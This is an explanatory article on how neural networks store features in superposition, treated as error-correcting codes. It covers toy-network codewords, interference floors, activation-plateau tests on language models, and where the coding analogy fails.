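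Elhage and colleagues' toy network did learn superposition when trained with squared error, but it applies a bias and a ReLU to each output after the readout, which remove small leaks. The compressed-computation network applies nothing after its readout, so every leak adds to the loss.

### The code that the network learned

The weights from features to neurons fell into two groups, one around 0.34 and one around −0.02. The large weights gave each feature a binary codeword, the set of five to seven neurons that the feature activated. Each of the 50 neurons belonged to 10 to 12 codewords.

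To check that these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced on its neurons to the neurons of another feature with an equally long codeword. The second feature's output was then always the largest. The set of neurons therefore determines which feature has the largest output, and the exact activations matter much less.

The trained readout was nearly a scaled *pseudoinverse* of the first layer, which is the matrix that comes closest to undoing that layer. Its cosine similarity to the pseudoinverse was 0.996, and replacing it with the pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%. Since the codewords share few neurons, this readout is close to taking an inner product with each codeword.

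If this description is right, we should be able to build an equivalent network by hand. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this with three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. They then tested different sets of codewords. In some sets, they swapped neurons between codewords so that pairs of codewords shared fewer neurons.

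| Codewords | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| The trained network's own | 1.13 |
| Random, five neurons each | 1.90 |
| Random, five neurons each, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Five neurons each, every neuron used equally often | 1.67 |
| Five neurons each, every neuron used equally often, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

The best of the designed codes was as good as the learned one, so the particular codewords that training found don't seem to be special. Their important properties are that they overlap little and use the neurons evenly.

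Counting pairs of neurons suggests why five neurons per codeword work well. Two codewords share at most one neuron if no pair of neurons appears in both. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. A codeword of five neurons contains 10 pairs, so 100 codewords need 1,000 distinct pairs, which is possible in principle. With six neurons each, they would need 1,500, so some codewords would have to share two neurons. The trained code averaged 5.5 neurons per codeword, slightly too many to avoid all shared pairs.

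If no two five-neuron codewords share more than one neuron, four active features can cover at most four of another feature's neurons. The code then meets Kautz and Singleton's stronger condition for up to four active features, so a decoder that reports a feature only when all five of its neurons are active would produce no false drops. In this task, only two features are active on average, and about half of those have negative values that should produce no output.

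The three-number description doesn't fully explain the network's performance. The large weights aren't all equal, and fitting each weight separately reduces the loss from 1.13 to 1.05 times that of the trained network. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the weights of a designed code that used every neuron equally often, those weights varied almost as much. They found that a larger network, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread its errors evenly, but they didn't check whether it had the same kind of codewords.

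### Reading codes from the signs of weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit look for codes mainly in the signs of the weights. Their theory, *feature channel coding*, is that trained networks use channels like those in Adler and Shavit's construction. A group of inputs shares a set of neurons, and that set is the group's code.

Their simplest example has 16 on-or-off inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs form eight pairs, and the network has to detect whether both inputs of any pair are on. To find a pair's code:

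1. Keep only the neurons with a positive weight to the output.
2. For each input, list the neurons among these that it has a positive weight to.
3. Find inputs with matching lists.

In one trained network, inputs 3 and 11 formed a pair, and both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons had negative biases, so they responded strongly only when both inputs were on. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different pairs and shared only neurons 0 and 4, so when those two inputs were on, the output received positive evidence from two neurons instead of six.

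The neurons with a negative weight to the output counteract this remaining evidence. On these neurons, the two inputs of a pair have weights of opposite sign, which cancel when both inputs are on. If only one is on, the neuron can fire and count against a positive answer.

Adler and colleagues could also recover the pairs without running the network. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. This almost always recovered every pair if the network had seen enough training data to learn the task.

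The network learned overlapping codes even though it had 16 neurons for eight pairs, enough to give each pair its own neuron. Neuron sharing is therefore not evidence that a network has too few neurons to avoid it. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to reach overlapping codes because many more solutions use them, but they haven't tested this.

They studied capacity with a harder task, in which the network had 32 inputs and had to detect whether any of m groups of four inputs was fully on. A neuron helps to code for a group if it has a positive weight to the output and positive weights from all four inputs. In the trained networks, about half of the d neurons had positive output weights, and about half of the 32 weights into each neuron were positive. This leaves 8d positive weights for coding. Each group uses four of them per coding neuron, so if the groups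 rarely overlap, the average number of coding neurons per group is at most about

8d / 4m = 2d/m.

Errors began when the average number of coding neurons per group fell below about two, which happened when there were about as many groups as neurons. The networks didn't find another method when the codes no longer fitted. Random signs would give d/32 coding neurons per group, because each of the d/2 suitable neurons has a 1 in 16 chance of having four positive weights. With 64 groups, the packing limit is also d/32, so a code can differ little from chance.

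Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition, because they fail when there are more groups than neurons. The theoretical limit of about d²/log d functions is much higher, but it applies to the best possible weights. Networks trained on groups of two inputs handled many more groups.

### A task that doesn't need a code

A network that only has to answer yes or no can sometimes avoid codewords. In another toy task, a network receives a first name and a last name and must decide whether they form the name of one of eight famous athletes. A code-like solution uses six neurons and assigns three to each athlete. A neuron fires when the first name and the last name both belong to athletes assigned to it, even if they are different athletes. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, while "Peyton Ruth", which combines two athletes' names, activates only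 two. Any two athletes share at most two neurons, so an output threshold of 2.5 always gives the right answer. The number of neurons grows only as 2 log₂ n, so 64 athletes would need 12.

When researchers trained a six-neuron network on this task, only a couple of its neurons worked this way. Others worked in pairs and used subtraction. Each first name had a score, such as 2 for "Peyton", and the matching last name had the opposite score, −2 for "Manning". A real athlete's scores add up to 0, but those of "Peyton" and "Ruth" (−1) add up to 1, which activates one neuron of the pair and counts against a positive answer. The weights in Adler and colleagues' network cancel in a similar way.

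Subtraction needs only two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no two share a name, but the weights must be more precise as the list grows. If the scores run from 1 to n, a wrong combination may differ from zero by only 1 while the weights are as large as n. In a two-neuron network trained on the task, random changes of about 10% to the weights were enough to cause mistakes.

The two neurons also output zero for every athlete, so later layers can't distinguish one athlete from another. The method therefore doesn't store the athletes in superposition. The code-like method is better suited to a network that must next look up each athlete's sport, since that requires keeping the athletes distinct. Compressed computation is a stronger test than the name task because it requires a separate output for every feature.

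### Whether the learned codes are better than random ones

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, a revised version of their paper on linear readouts, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared the interference in trained codes with the smallest that any linear readout can achieve. Measured as the average squared interference between two features, this *floor* is the square of the Welch bound. As we saw earlier, random codes are also close to the floor, so a trained code's closeness to it doesn't by itself show that training found an efficient arrangement.

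Borobia and colleagues explain this with a quantity called *leverage*. For feature i, it is

h_i = w_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹w_i.

The leverage h_i is 1 if no combination of the other directions can reproduce w_i, and it falls towards 0 as they reproduce it more easily. The best linear readout of feature i picks up a total squared interference of 1/h_i − 1 from the other features. Because the leverages always add up to d, the average interference is lowest when they all equal d/n, where it equals the floor. The distance from the floor therefore measures only how unevenly the features share the d dimensions.

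A code can reach the floor and still be useless. If we assign each of 1,000 perpendicular directions to ten different features, all 10,000 features have a leverage of 1/10 and the code is exactly at the floor. But its minimum distance is zero, so no decoder can tell apart the ten features that share a direction.

Borobia and colleagues also calculated a more informative limit, κ. When features are either on or off and fewer than κ are on, some linear readout with a threshold can detect every feature, whichever others are on. The readout can use any weights, whereas the exact threshold test in an earlier section used only the feature directions. The table gives both measures for compressed-computation networks with twice as many features as neurons.

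| Code | Interference relative to the floor, d = 50 | κ, d = 50 | κ, d = 200 | κ, d = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the fourth power | 1.0006 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Trained with squared error | 18.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Random | 1.02 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

The floor clearly separates the two losses, because a network that ignores half its features shares its dimensions very unevenly, but it barely separates the fourth-power code from a random one. The κ values show a modest advantage for the fourth-power code, which handles one or two more active features in the worst case. This advantage stops growing between 200 and 400 neurons, and relative to the random code it falls from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Every network was trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may still have been improving when training stopped.

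Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices as codes taken from language models. In all 40, the best linear readout had between 0.5% and 20% more interference than in a random code of the same size. Sixteen were weight matrices from a language model's own layers, and the other 24 came from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set.

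This excess seems to come from what the language model learned. Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model were within 0.7% of the floor, and in all ten layers tested they were closer to it than those trained on the real model. This comparison was possible for only one model. The measure also counts directions that an autoencoder never uses, so two autoencoders that behave identically can get different scores.

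## Testing a language model for preference for pure directions

We can check a toy network's code because we know its features. In a language model we have only candidate directions, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim test how the model responds to them. They push an activation along one candidate direction or a mixture of two, and measure how much the activations in later layers change. If the model corrects interference, it should take a larger push along the mixture to produce the same change. The test builds on two years of similar experiments, one of which gave a misleading result.

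### Plateaus around real activations

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector of activations for each one. Each layer adds its output to this vector, called the *residual stream*. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took the vector from an early layer of a small language model and rotated it in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations had no such plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus because, in theory, a network that computes in superposition has to remove small errors.

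In a second experiment, they moved one real activation towards another. The output changed sooner than when they moved it towards an artificial vector, which suggested that the model was more sensitive to directions made of real features. But the direction from x to y is y − x, so moving along it also removes part of x. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two other activations, which leaves x out. With this change, real and artificial differences had almost the same effect over about two million tokens. In a note added to the original post, Heimersheim said he was less confident in the result on sensitive directions.

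Lee and Heimersheim also found that whether a direction looks special depends on the baseline. Directions from sparse autoencoders always changed the output more than completely random directions did. But when the random directions matched the covariance of real activations, directions from some autoencoders had more effect than the random ones and directions from others had less.

If features simply add up, we should be able to build a realistic activation from autoencoder directions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by replacing each direction active on a real input with another that was active about equally often. In a better version, they also matched how much each direction overlapped with the strongest one. When they moved real activations towards these synthetic ones, the later layers changed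 most sharply after an average distance of 21.7, compared with 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random vectors.

The synthetic activations therefore behaved almost like real ones as endpoints, but not as starting points, since the plateaus around them were no larger than those around random vectors. If every sparse sum of features were a codeword, we would expect each sum to have a plateau around it. The model may instead correct errors only around combinations that occur in text, or the autoencoder's directions may not be the model's features.

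Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from the activations for one prompt to those for another. When the prompts called for different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the model's output stayed close to that for the first prompt and then jumped to that for the second. Between prompts with similar meanings, the output changed at a steady rate. The plateaus develop during training. In untrained models, the output changed steadily even between unrelated prompts, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models.

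Experiments in 2025 on a larger version of GPT-2 traced the plateaus to the model's feedforward blocks. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, whose neurons process each token separately. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the feedforward outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus became flatter with every additional layer between the push and the measurement, and they also appeared in a version of the model without normalisation. These results fit the idea that neurons carry out many small cleaning steps, although the experiments don't show which errors those steps remove.

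### How the test works

Comparing candidate directions with their own mixtures avoids the problem of choosing a random baseline. For each pair of directions, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take 30 activations from layer 2, each from the last token of a five-token piece of web text.
2. For each activation h, remove any part of the two directions that is parallel to h, make the directions perpendicular to each other and rescale them to unit length. Call the results u_1 and u_2.
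3. Mix them in different proportions using u(φ) = cos φ · u_1 + sin φ · u_2. Here φ = 0° gives the first direction, 90° the second and 45° an equal mixture.
4. Rotate h towards the mixture by an angle α, keeping its length constant:

   h(α, φ) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u(φ).

5. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved. Take the median over the 30 activations.
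6. Find the largest movement that each pure direction produces at any angle, and set the threshold to half of the smaller one.
7. For each φ, record the smallest α at which the movement exceeds the threshold. This is the *plateau-breaking angle*, α(φ).
8. Find the exponent p that best fits

   (sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α_1)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α_2)^p = 1,

   where α_1 and α_2 are the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions.

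The last equation is the superellipse from the earlier section on mixtures. It uses sin α in place of length because rotating h by α moves it sideways by ‖h‖ sin α. Starting at layer 2 and measuring near the end leaves as many layers as possible to flatten the plateau.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used three kinds of candidate direction:

- *Contrastive* directions are differences between the average activations for two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33 of them, covering 14 concepts such as gender and tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages.
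- *MELBO* directions come from a search for the unit-length push that changes a later layer the most. The search needs no labelled prompts.
- *Autoencoder* directions were the 33 most active in a published sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 directions.

They also used three kinds of control direction. The first kind was completely random. The second was principal components (PCA), the perpendicular directions along which real activations vary most. They computed the third kind, *random-difference* directions, with the contrastive recipe, but averaged the differences between 30 randomly paired activations, so the pairs had no concept in common.

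The 33 contrastive directions form 528 pairs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 pairs whose overlap was below 0.1 in absolute value, because making two similar directions perpendicular changes what they represent. They tested 528 MELBO pairs and kept 710 of the 780 random-difference pairs.

### A small preference for pure directions

The main results come from Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters. The last column shows how much extra sideways movement an equal mixture needs to end the plateau, calculated from the mean exponent using the factor 2^(1/2 − 1/p) from the earlier section.

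| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra movement for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| Autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive and autoencoder intervals lie entirely above the control intervals. The MELBO interval overlaps all three control intervals, so it is weaker evidence. The MELBO search also tends to produce a high exponent, because it selects directions that change later layers more than nearby directions do. If both directions in a pair have this property, mixtures close to either direction must have less effect than that direction.

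A preference of 6% means that the model is only slightly less sensitive to an equal mixture of two features than to a pure direction. If a pure direction ends the plateau at 30 degrees, an equal mixture ends it at about 32 degrees when p = 2.42. With an independent threshold for each direction, the mixture would need 41% more movement and would end the plateau at 45 degrees.

The steered model's output also shows this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations towards their "poverty" and "female" directions while the model completed a sentence about meeting someone. Each direction alone produced text on its theme, and the mixture produced text about a homeless woman. The exponent for the underlying pair of wealth and gender directions was 2.40, close to the contrastive average.

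The preference could matter more for interference from many features. By the same formula with p = 2.42, an equal mixture of 13 perpendicular directions needs 25% more movement than a single direction, and a mixture of 1,000 needs 82% more. But these figures assume that an exponent fitted to pairs also applies to larger mixtures. That assumption failed in the toy denoising network, where the full sum greatly overestimated how far random directions had to go.

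Two of the controls are less demanding than they seem. An equal mixture of two random directions is another random direction, so an unbiased procedure should give an exponent near 2 whatever the model does. Much the same is true of random-difference directions, because each averages 30 unrelated differences and a mixture of two averages 60, which gives a very similar kind of vector. These controls show that the procedure doesn't produce high exponents by itself, but they don't rule out high exponents for distinctive directions that aren't features. The PCA control is more useful here, because a mixture of two principal components is not usually a principal component.

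### Rotating the directions and changing the setup

If the exponent reflects something about the contrastive directions, it should fall as we rotate away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 40 contrastive pairs and gradually turned each direction towards a random perpendicular one. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. It would probably also fall if the contrastive directions were only close to the true features, so we can't use this test to measure how closely they match.

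The toy denoising network can help with that question because its features are known. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used random weights for this check and fitted only two scaling factors. With 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, the median exponents for the true feature directions ranged from 3 to 3.4 and were highest in the most crowded network. Directions with an inner product of about 0.8 with the true ones gave only 2.3 to 2.6.

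Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that 2.3 is probably a lower bound for the language model's real features. An exponent of 3 to 3.4 would mean that an equal mixture needs 12% to 15% more movement than a pure direction. This is plausible, but we don't know whether errors in the candidate directions have the same effect in a language model. The toy network has only two layers and an unusual nonlinearity, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim place little weight on its exact values.

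The result for contrastive directions was stable across many changes to the setup. These included pushing at layers 5, 10 and 20, measuring at earlier layers, halving and doubling the threshold, and using other tokens and sources of text, including Chinese articles and computer code. The test was also repeated on five more models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Mean exponents across all these changes ranged from 2.24 to 2.63.

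The other models are especially important because Janiak and colleagues reported that Gemma was a "notable exception" to the pattern of stable regions in several model families. They didn't say which version of Gemma they tried. The other models show that the contrastive result doesn't depend on Gemma, but the published comparisons with autoencoder, MELBO and control directions still depend on it.

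### Explanations other than error correction

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued in 2024 that neither plateaus nor sensitive directions require superposition. A model that works well should give similar outputs for similar inputs, which produces plateaus around real activations. If it also reads information along particular directions, moving an activation along those directions should change the output most. Heimersheim agreed that the experiments couldn't distinguish models with and without superposition, but replied that the argument doesn't explain how the model keeps its output stable, and that some form of error correction still seemed necessary.

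The same objection applies to the exponent. A network with a separate dimension and threshold for each feature would have a very high exponent without any superposition. We would expect an exponent above 2 from a network that corrects interference, but we need other evidence to conclude that the network stores more features than dimensions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may reflect a more general robustness that the model learns in training. They argue that their main finding, the difference between candidate directions and controls, holds whatever causes the plateaus. This supports the claim that the model responds differently to the candidate directions, but not the further claim that this difference serves to correct interference.

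Another possibility is that real activations lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the full space. Later layers might then return any stray activation to the surface without treating features separately. In a simple version of this account, a mixture should meet extra resistance only if it leads away from realistic activations. The wealth and gender pair is slight evidence against this version, because its mixture led to ordinary text about a poor woman but still had an exponent of 2.40. A better test would compare pairs of concepts that often occur together with pairs that rarely do.

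Correction between neighbouring layers is another possible source of robustness. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found layers that counteract part of what the previous layer added, in five of the seven model families they examined. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. This could remove errors without a fixed threshold for each feature direction, because the correction depends on what the previous layer added.

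Heimersheim co-authored all the plateau experiments described so far. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), a separate group (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues) passed circles of activations through several layers of four language models and measured where the layers stretched or compressed them. Real activations lay in compressed regions, or *basins*, and a strongly stretched region, or *barrier*, separated one real activation from another. Synthetic activations with similar statistics usually shared a basin with no barrier between them. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to nearly 1.00, where 0.5 is chance.

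As the synthetic activations passed through the model, many of them at first became shorter while real activations grew, but after more layers their growth approached that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers, which is consistent with the finding that plateaus become flatter from layer to layer. The missing barriers are consistent with the weak plateaus that Giglemiani and colleagues found around synthetic activations.

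In the coding model, these basins are consistent with a codebook in which each permitted sum of features is a codeword, because a real activation combines many features. They don't show whether the language model protects each feature separately. The manifold account also predicts basins around realistic activations.

Finlayson and colleagues did find basins related to particular features. Activations from English, Chinese and Greek text each fell in their own basin. To make a model switch from English to Chinese, they adjusted the strength of the push for each activation so that it landed in the Chinese basin. On web text, the model's top choice was then a Chinese token 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the best fixed strength. This modest gain shows that the positions of the basins help to predict what the model will write.

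### Mistakes that would give a misleading exponent

A threshold that is too low would hide any preference. For a very small push v, the change in a later layer is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives. The squared length of this change is vᵀJᵀJv, a quadratic form, so even a network with strong error correction would look quadratic. Halving the threshold left the mean exponent above 2 in the language models, so the published threshold doesn't seem to have this problem.

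Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions, but this also failed because the directions' effects on the model's predictions varied by a factor of up to 70. The weakest directions never reached the threshold and the strongest crossed it almost immediately, so the researchers set a threshold for each pair instead.

Mixing the directions with only positive weights can create a false preference for pure directions. Suppose the response is quadratic and two perpendicular directions are equally sensitive, but their effects on the later layer have a cosine of −0.11. The effects partly cancel in u_1 + u_2, so that direction needs about 6% more movement than a pure direction to produce the same response, as it would on a superellipse with p = 2.42. The actual contour is a tilted ellipse, but it differs from that superellipse by only about 1%, which is similar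 to the fitting errors in the experiment.

The opposite mixture, u_1 − u_2, would reveal the mistake because it would need about 5% less movement than a pure direction, but the published procedure uses only positive weights. For random directions, tilts either way are equally likely, so they should largely cancel over many pairs. They may not cancel for contrastive directions, because the experimenter chooses which prompts count as positive. Repeating the test with u_1 − u_2 would show how much of the measured preference comes from this effect.

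The results also depend on how the experiment measures change. Many experiments use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities. Giglemiani and colleagues found that this measure produced a flat region followed by a jump even when they pushed the final layer's activations, which no later layers could correct. Distance between activations avoids this problem, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used it for their main results.

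The 318 contrastive pairs come from 33 directions, so each direction appears in about 19 pairs, and an unusual direction affects every pair it appears in. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim resampled directions instead of pairs, because treating the pairs as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for directions that maximise p, which would have given them a way to find features without labelled examples. In preliminary experiments, the search found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features, so they concluded that an exponent above 2 appears to be necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

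## Where the comparison with codes fails

Coding theory assumes that noise is unrelated to the message, that messages come from a fixed list, that the designer wants as few decoding errors as possible, and that the receiver knows the codebook. Trained networks violate all four assumptions to some degree. A richer coding model corrects some of the resulting errors in the comparison, but not all.

### Interference is not random noise

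On a telephone line, sending a message twice produces two different sets of errors, so the receiver can compare the copies. In a network, the same active features always produce the same interference, so reading the activation vector h again gives the same error. The only randomness is in which features the text activates.

Our estimate of 0.11 for typical interference assumed that the overlaps of the 13 active features have unrelated signs. Suppose that chess has 50 features whose directions all overlap by 0.05, and that a text about chess activates 13 of them. Each of the other 37 has a reading of 13 × 0.05 = 0.65, so all 37 exceed the threshold of 0.5 and are false alarms, compared with the 0.06 we expected with independent noise. Subtracting the average interference from every reading, as the bias proposed by Ivanitskiy and colleagues does, wouldn't help, because most texts aren't about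 chess and the average is therefore close to zero.

Errors of this kind come in bursts, and the false alarms concern the same subject as the text. We can look for them by measuring the error rate on real inputs, then measuring it again after shuffling each feature's values between inputs. Shuffling preserves how often each feature occurs but separates it from the features it usually occurs with. If the error rate changes a lot, the assumption that features are independent is poor.

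An attacker can also choose the interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that many small activations can add up to more interference than the negative bias can remove. In our example, about 5,000 features have a positive overlap with any given feature, and these overlaps add up to about 126. Activating each of the 5,000 at only 0.004 therefore raises the given feature's reading by about 0.5.

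Worst-case guarantees still hold, because they cover every support, but for our random codebook the coherence condition allows only three active features and the exact threshold test only four. A less drastic fix is to give the decoder the probability of each support, so that it chooses the most probable codeword instead of the nearest one. For example, the best threshold for a feature that is active on 0.13% of inputs was 0.59. If "Christmas" is such a feature, and its probability rises to 30% when "December" is active, its best threshold falls to 0.51. An overlap of 0.08 between the two directions has the same effect, because "December" then adds 0.08 to the reading for "Christmas", so some interference is useful.

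### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that networks trained on real text use this kind of interference extensively. In their *Bag-of-Words Superposition* setup, each of 10,000 common words is a feature. They joined 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and set a word's feature to 1 if the word appeared anywhere in them. They trained Elhage and colleagues' toy network to compress and rebuild about 1.6 million of these word lists. The features are known exactly, as in other toy experiments, but they occur together as they do in real text.

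Interference can help when two words always appear together, as "Hong" and "Kong" might in an imaginary collection of texts. If both words have the same direction, with a length of 1/√2, each contributes 1/2 to its own reading and 1/2 to the other's whenever they appear, so both readings are exactly 1. The code's minimum distance is zero, the worst possible value, but the network never makes a mistake because it never has to tell the words apart.

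The same thing happens whenever the inputs vary in no more than d independent ways. A linear network can then choose W so that WᵀWx = x for every input that occurs. Feature i supplies ‖w_i‖²x_i of its own reading, so the interference must supply the rest:

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖w_i‖²)x_i.

Real text satisfies this condition only approximately. The leftover interference can still cause false alarms, which a ReLU and a negative bias can remove.

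*Weight decay*, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours the helpful arrangement. A network that treats interference as noise needs a direction of length about 1 for each of the n features, so its squared weights sum to about n. In the linear solution above, they sum to at most d, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and at most 1,000.

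The experimental results are consistent with this account. With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The twelve months lay in order around a circle, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 even though none of their directions were perpendicular. Our earlier lower limit on the error of linear readouts doesn't apply here, because it holds only for independent features.

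When "Christmas" was the only active word, its output was about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" supplied much of the rest, and interference improved the output in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". The percentage was the same for "Beatles", whose R² was above 0.5 in real passages but near zero when the word was active alone. Someone who tested one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the network had not stored "Beatles".

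Filtering still matters in these networks. In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words reached an R² of 0.5 with a linear readout, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one to do so. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a different collection of web text and in a small transformer, but they don't yet have a general rule for when each mechanism dominates.

Correlations between inputs also make a random codebook a worse model of the learned one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained networks from ten random starting points to store 30 features in ten dimensions, then compared the pattern of overlaps between runs. The patterns had a correlation of only 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.88 when correlations linked all of them. In the second case, the data largely determined which features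 were close together.

Engineers can design a code around the statistics of its messages, which is called joint source-channel coding. This is a better comparison for such networks, but calculating an error rate then requires the joint probabilities of the features as well as n, d and k.

### Graded values leave nothing to snap to

A decoder can repair a damaged word because only certain words could have been sent. But if a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a reading of 0.63 may be a damaged 0.6 or a correct 0.63.

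Rounding makes such readings worse. Suppose the values of active features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 13 active features in 1,000 dimensions, interference has a mean square of about 0.0043. Rounding each reading to 0 or 1 adds 1/12, or 0.083, which makes the total error about 20 times as large. Rounding to more closely spaced levels adds less error, but it is still worse than not rounding. If the levels are a distance s apart, rounding adds s²/12, because for evenly spread values the rounding error is unrelated to the interference.

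Some networks need graded values. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to classify where one American city lies relative to another, such as north or south-west. The network learned a direction for each of the two map coordinates, and these directions predicted the positions of unseen cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only these directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. Every point on the map is a valid value, so a cleaning step that moved each city to the nearest of a few points would damage the answers.

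Being inactive is still a discrete state, so a threshold can remove the interference on inactive features without rounding any active value. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that small interference has no effect in real networks, whereas any positive interference adds to the loss in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. Its evidence is that sparse autoencoders that round small values to zero outperformed ordinary ones. That result shows what works for autoencoders, so it supports the claim about real networks only indirectly.

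The essay also describes an image classifier that changed its answer from "cougar" to "fire screen" when researchers scaled up the activations of one layer. If the length of h only expressed how strongly each feature was present, scaling should have increased the network's confidence in "cougar". Fixed thresholds could explain the change, because scaling h also scales the interference, which may then exceed the thresholds.

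A suitable coding model therefore has messages made up of a discrete list of active features and a continuous value for each. Compressed sensing already works this way. Error correction applies to the list, while the values can only become more accurate if the network reduces the interference itself. We can test whether a feature is discrete by increasing it gradually and measuring how later layers respond. The response should change in steps if the network restores discrete values, and smoothly above the threshold if it preserves graded values.

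### Training doesn't minimise decoding errors

Training a toy network minimises an average error weighted by each feature's frequency and importance, whereas a coding guarantee covers every feature equally.

Suppose that 1,000 of our 10,000 features are each active on one input in a million. If every feature is equally important, dropping these 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average squared error per input, whereas ignoring all 10,000 would give an error of 13. Dropping them also raises the chance of recovering the wrong support by only about 0.1 percentage points. But each dropped feature is missed every time it occurs, because its column in W has length zero and its codeword is therefore the same as the one for no active features.

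Under squared error, which features share dimensions can also depend on their importance. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified toy model in which the most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get none, and a group in between may share. Sharing helps in this model only if a feature's values have a *kurtosis* (a measure of how much rare, large values contribute to the variation) above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is either on or off has a kurtosis above 3 if it is active on less than about 21% of inputs. The calculation does not guarantee a minimum distance.

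The word experiment suggests that many features go unprotected. The 4,595 words that reached an R² of 0.5 are less than half of the vocabulary, so the rest apparently didn't reach it with either kind of readout. Prieto and colleagues also found that words with an R² below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters. At 200 dimensions, words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate regions even though the network rebuilt many of them poorly. So a sensible arrangement of directions doesn't show that a network can read each feature accurately.

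Engineers use *unequal error protection* for messages in which some parts matter more than others. We could adapt the comparison with codes in a similar way, by giving each feature its own importance weight, threshold and permitted error rate. We choose the importance weights in a toy network. But a language model learns to predict text, so a feature's importance depends on how much an error in it harms those predictions, which we would have to measure separately.

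### Features that need more than one direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found features that occupy a plane. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent features, or into two that are never active together. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also has circles for days and months.

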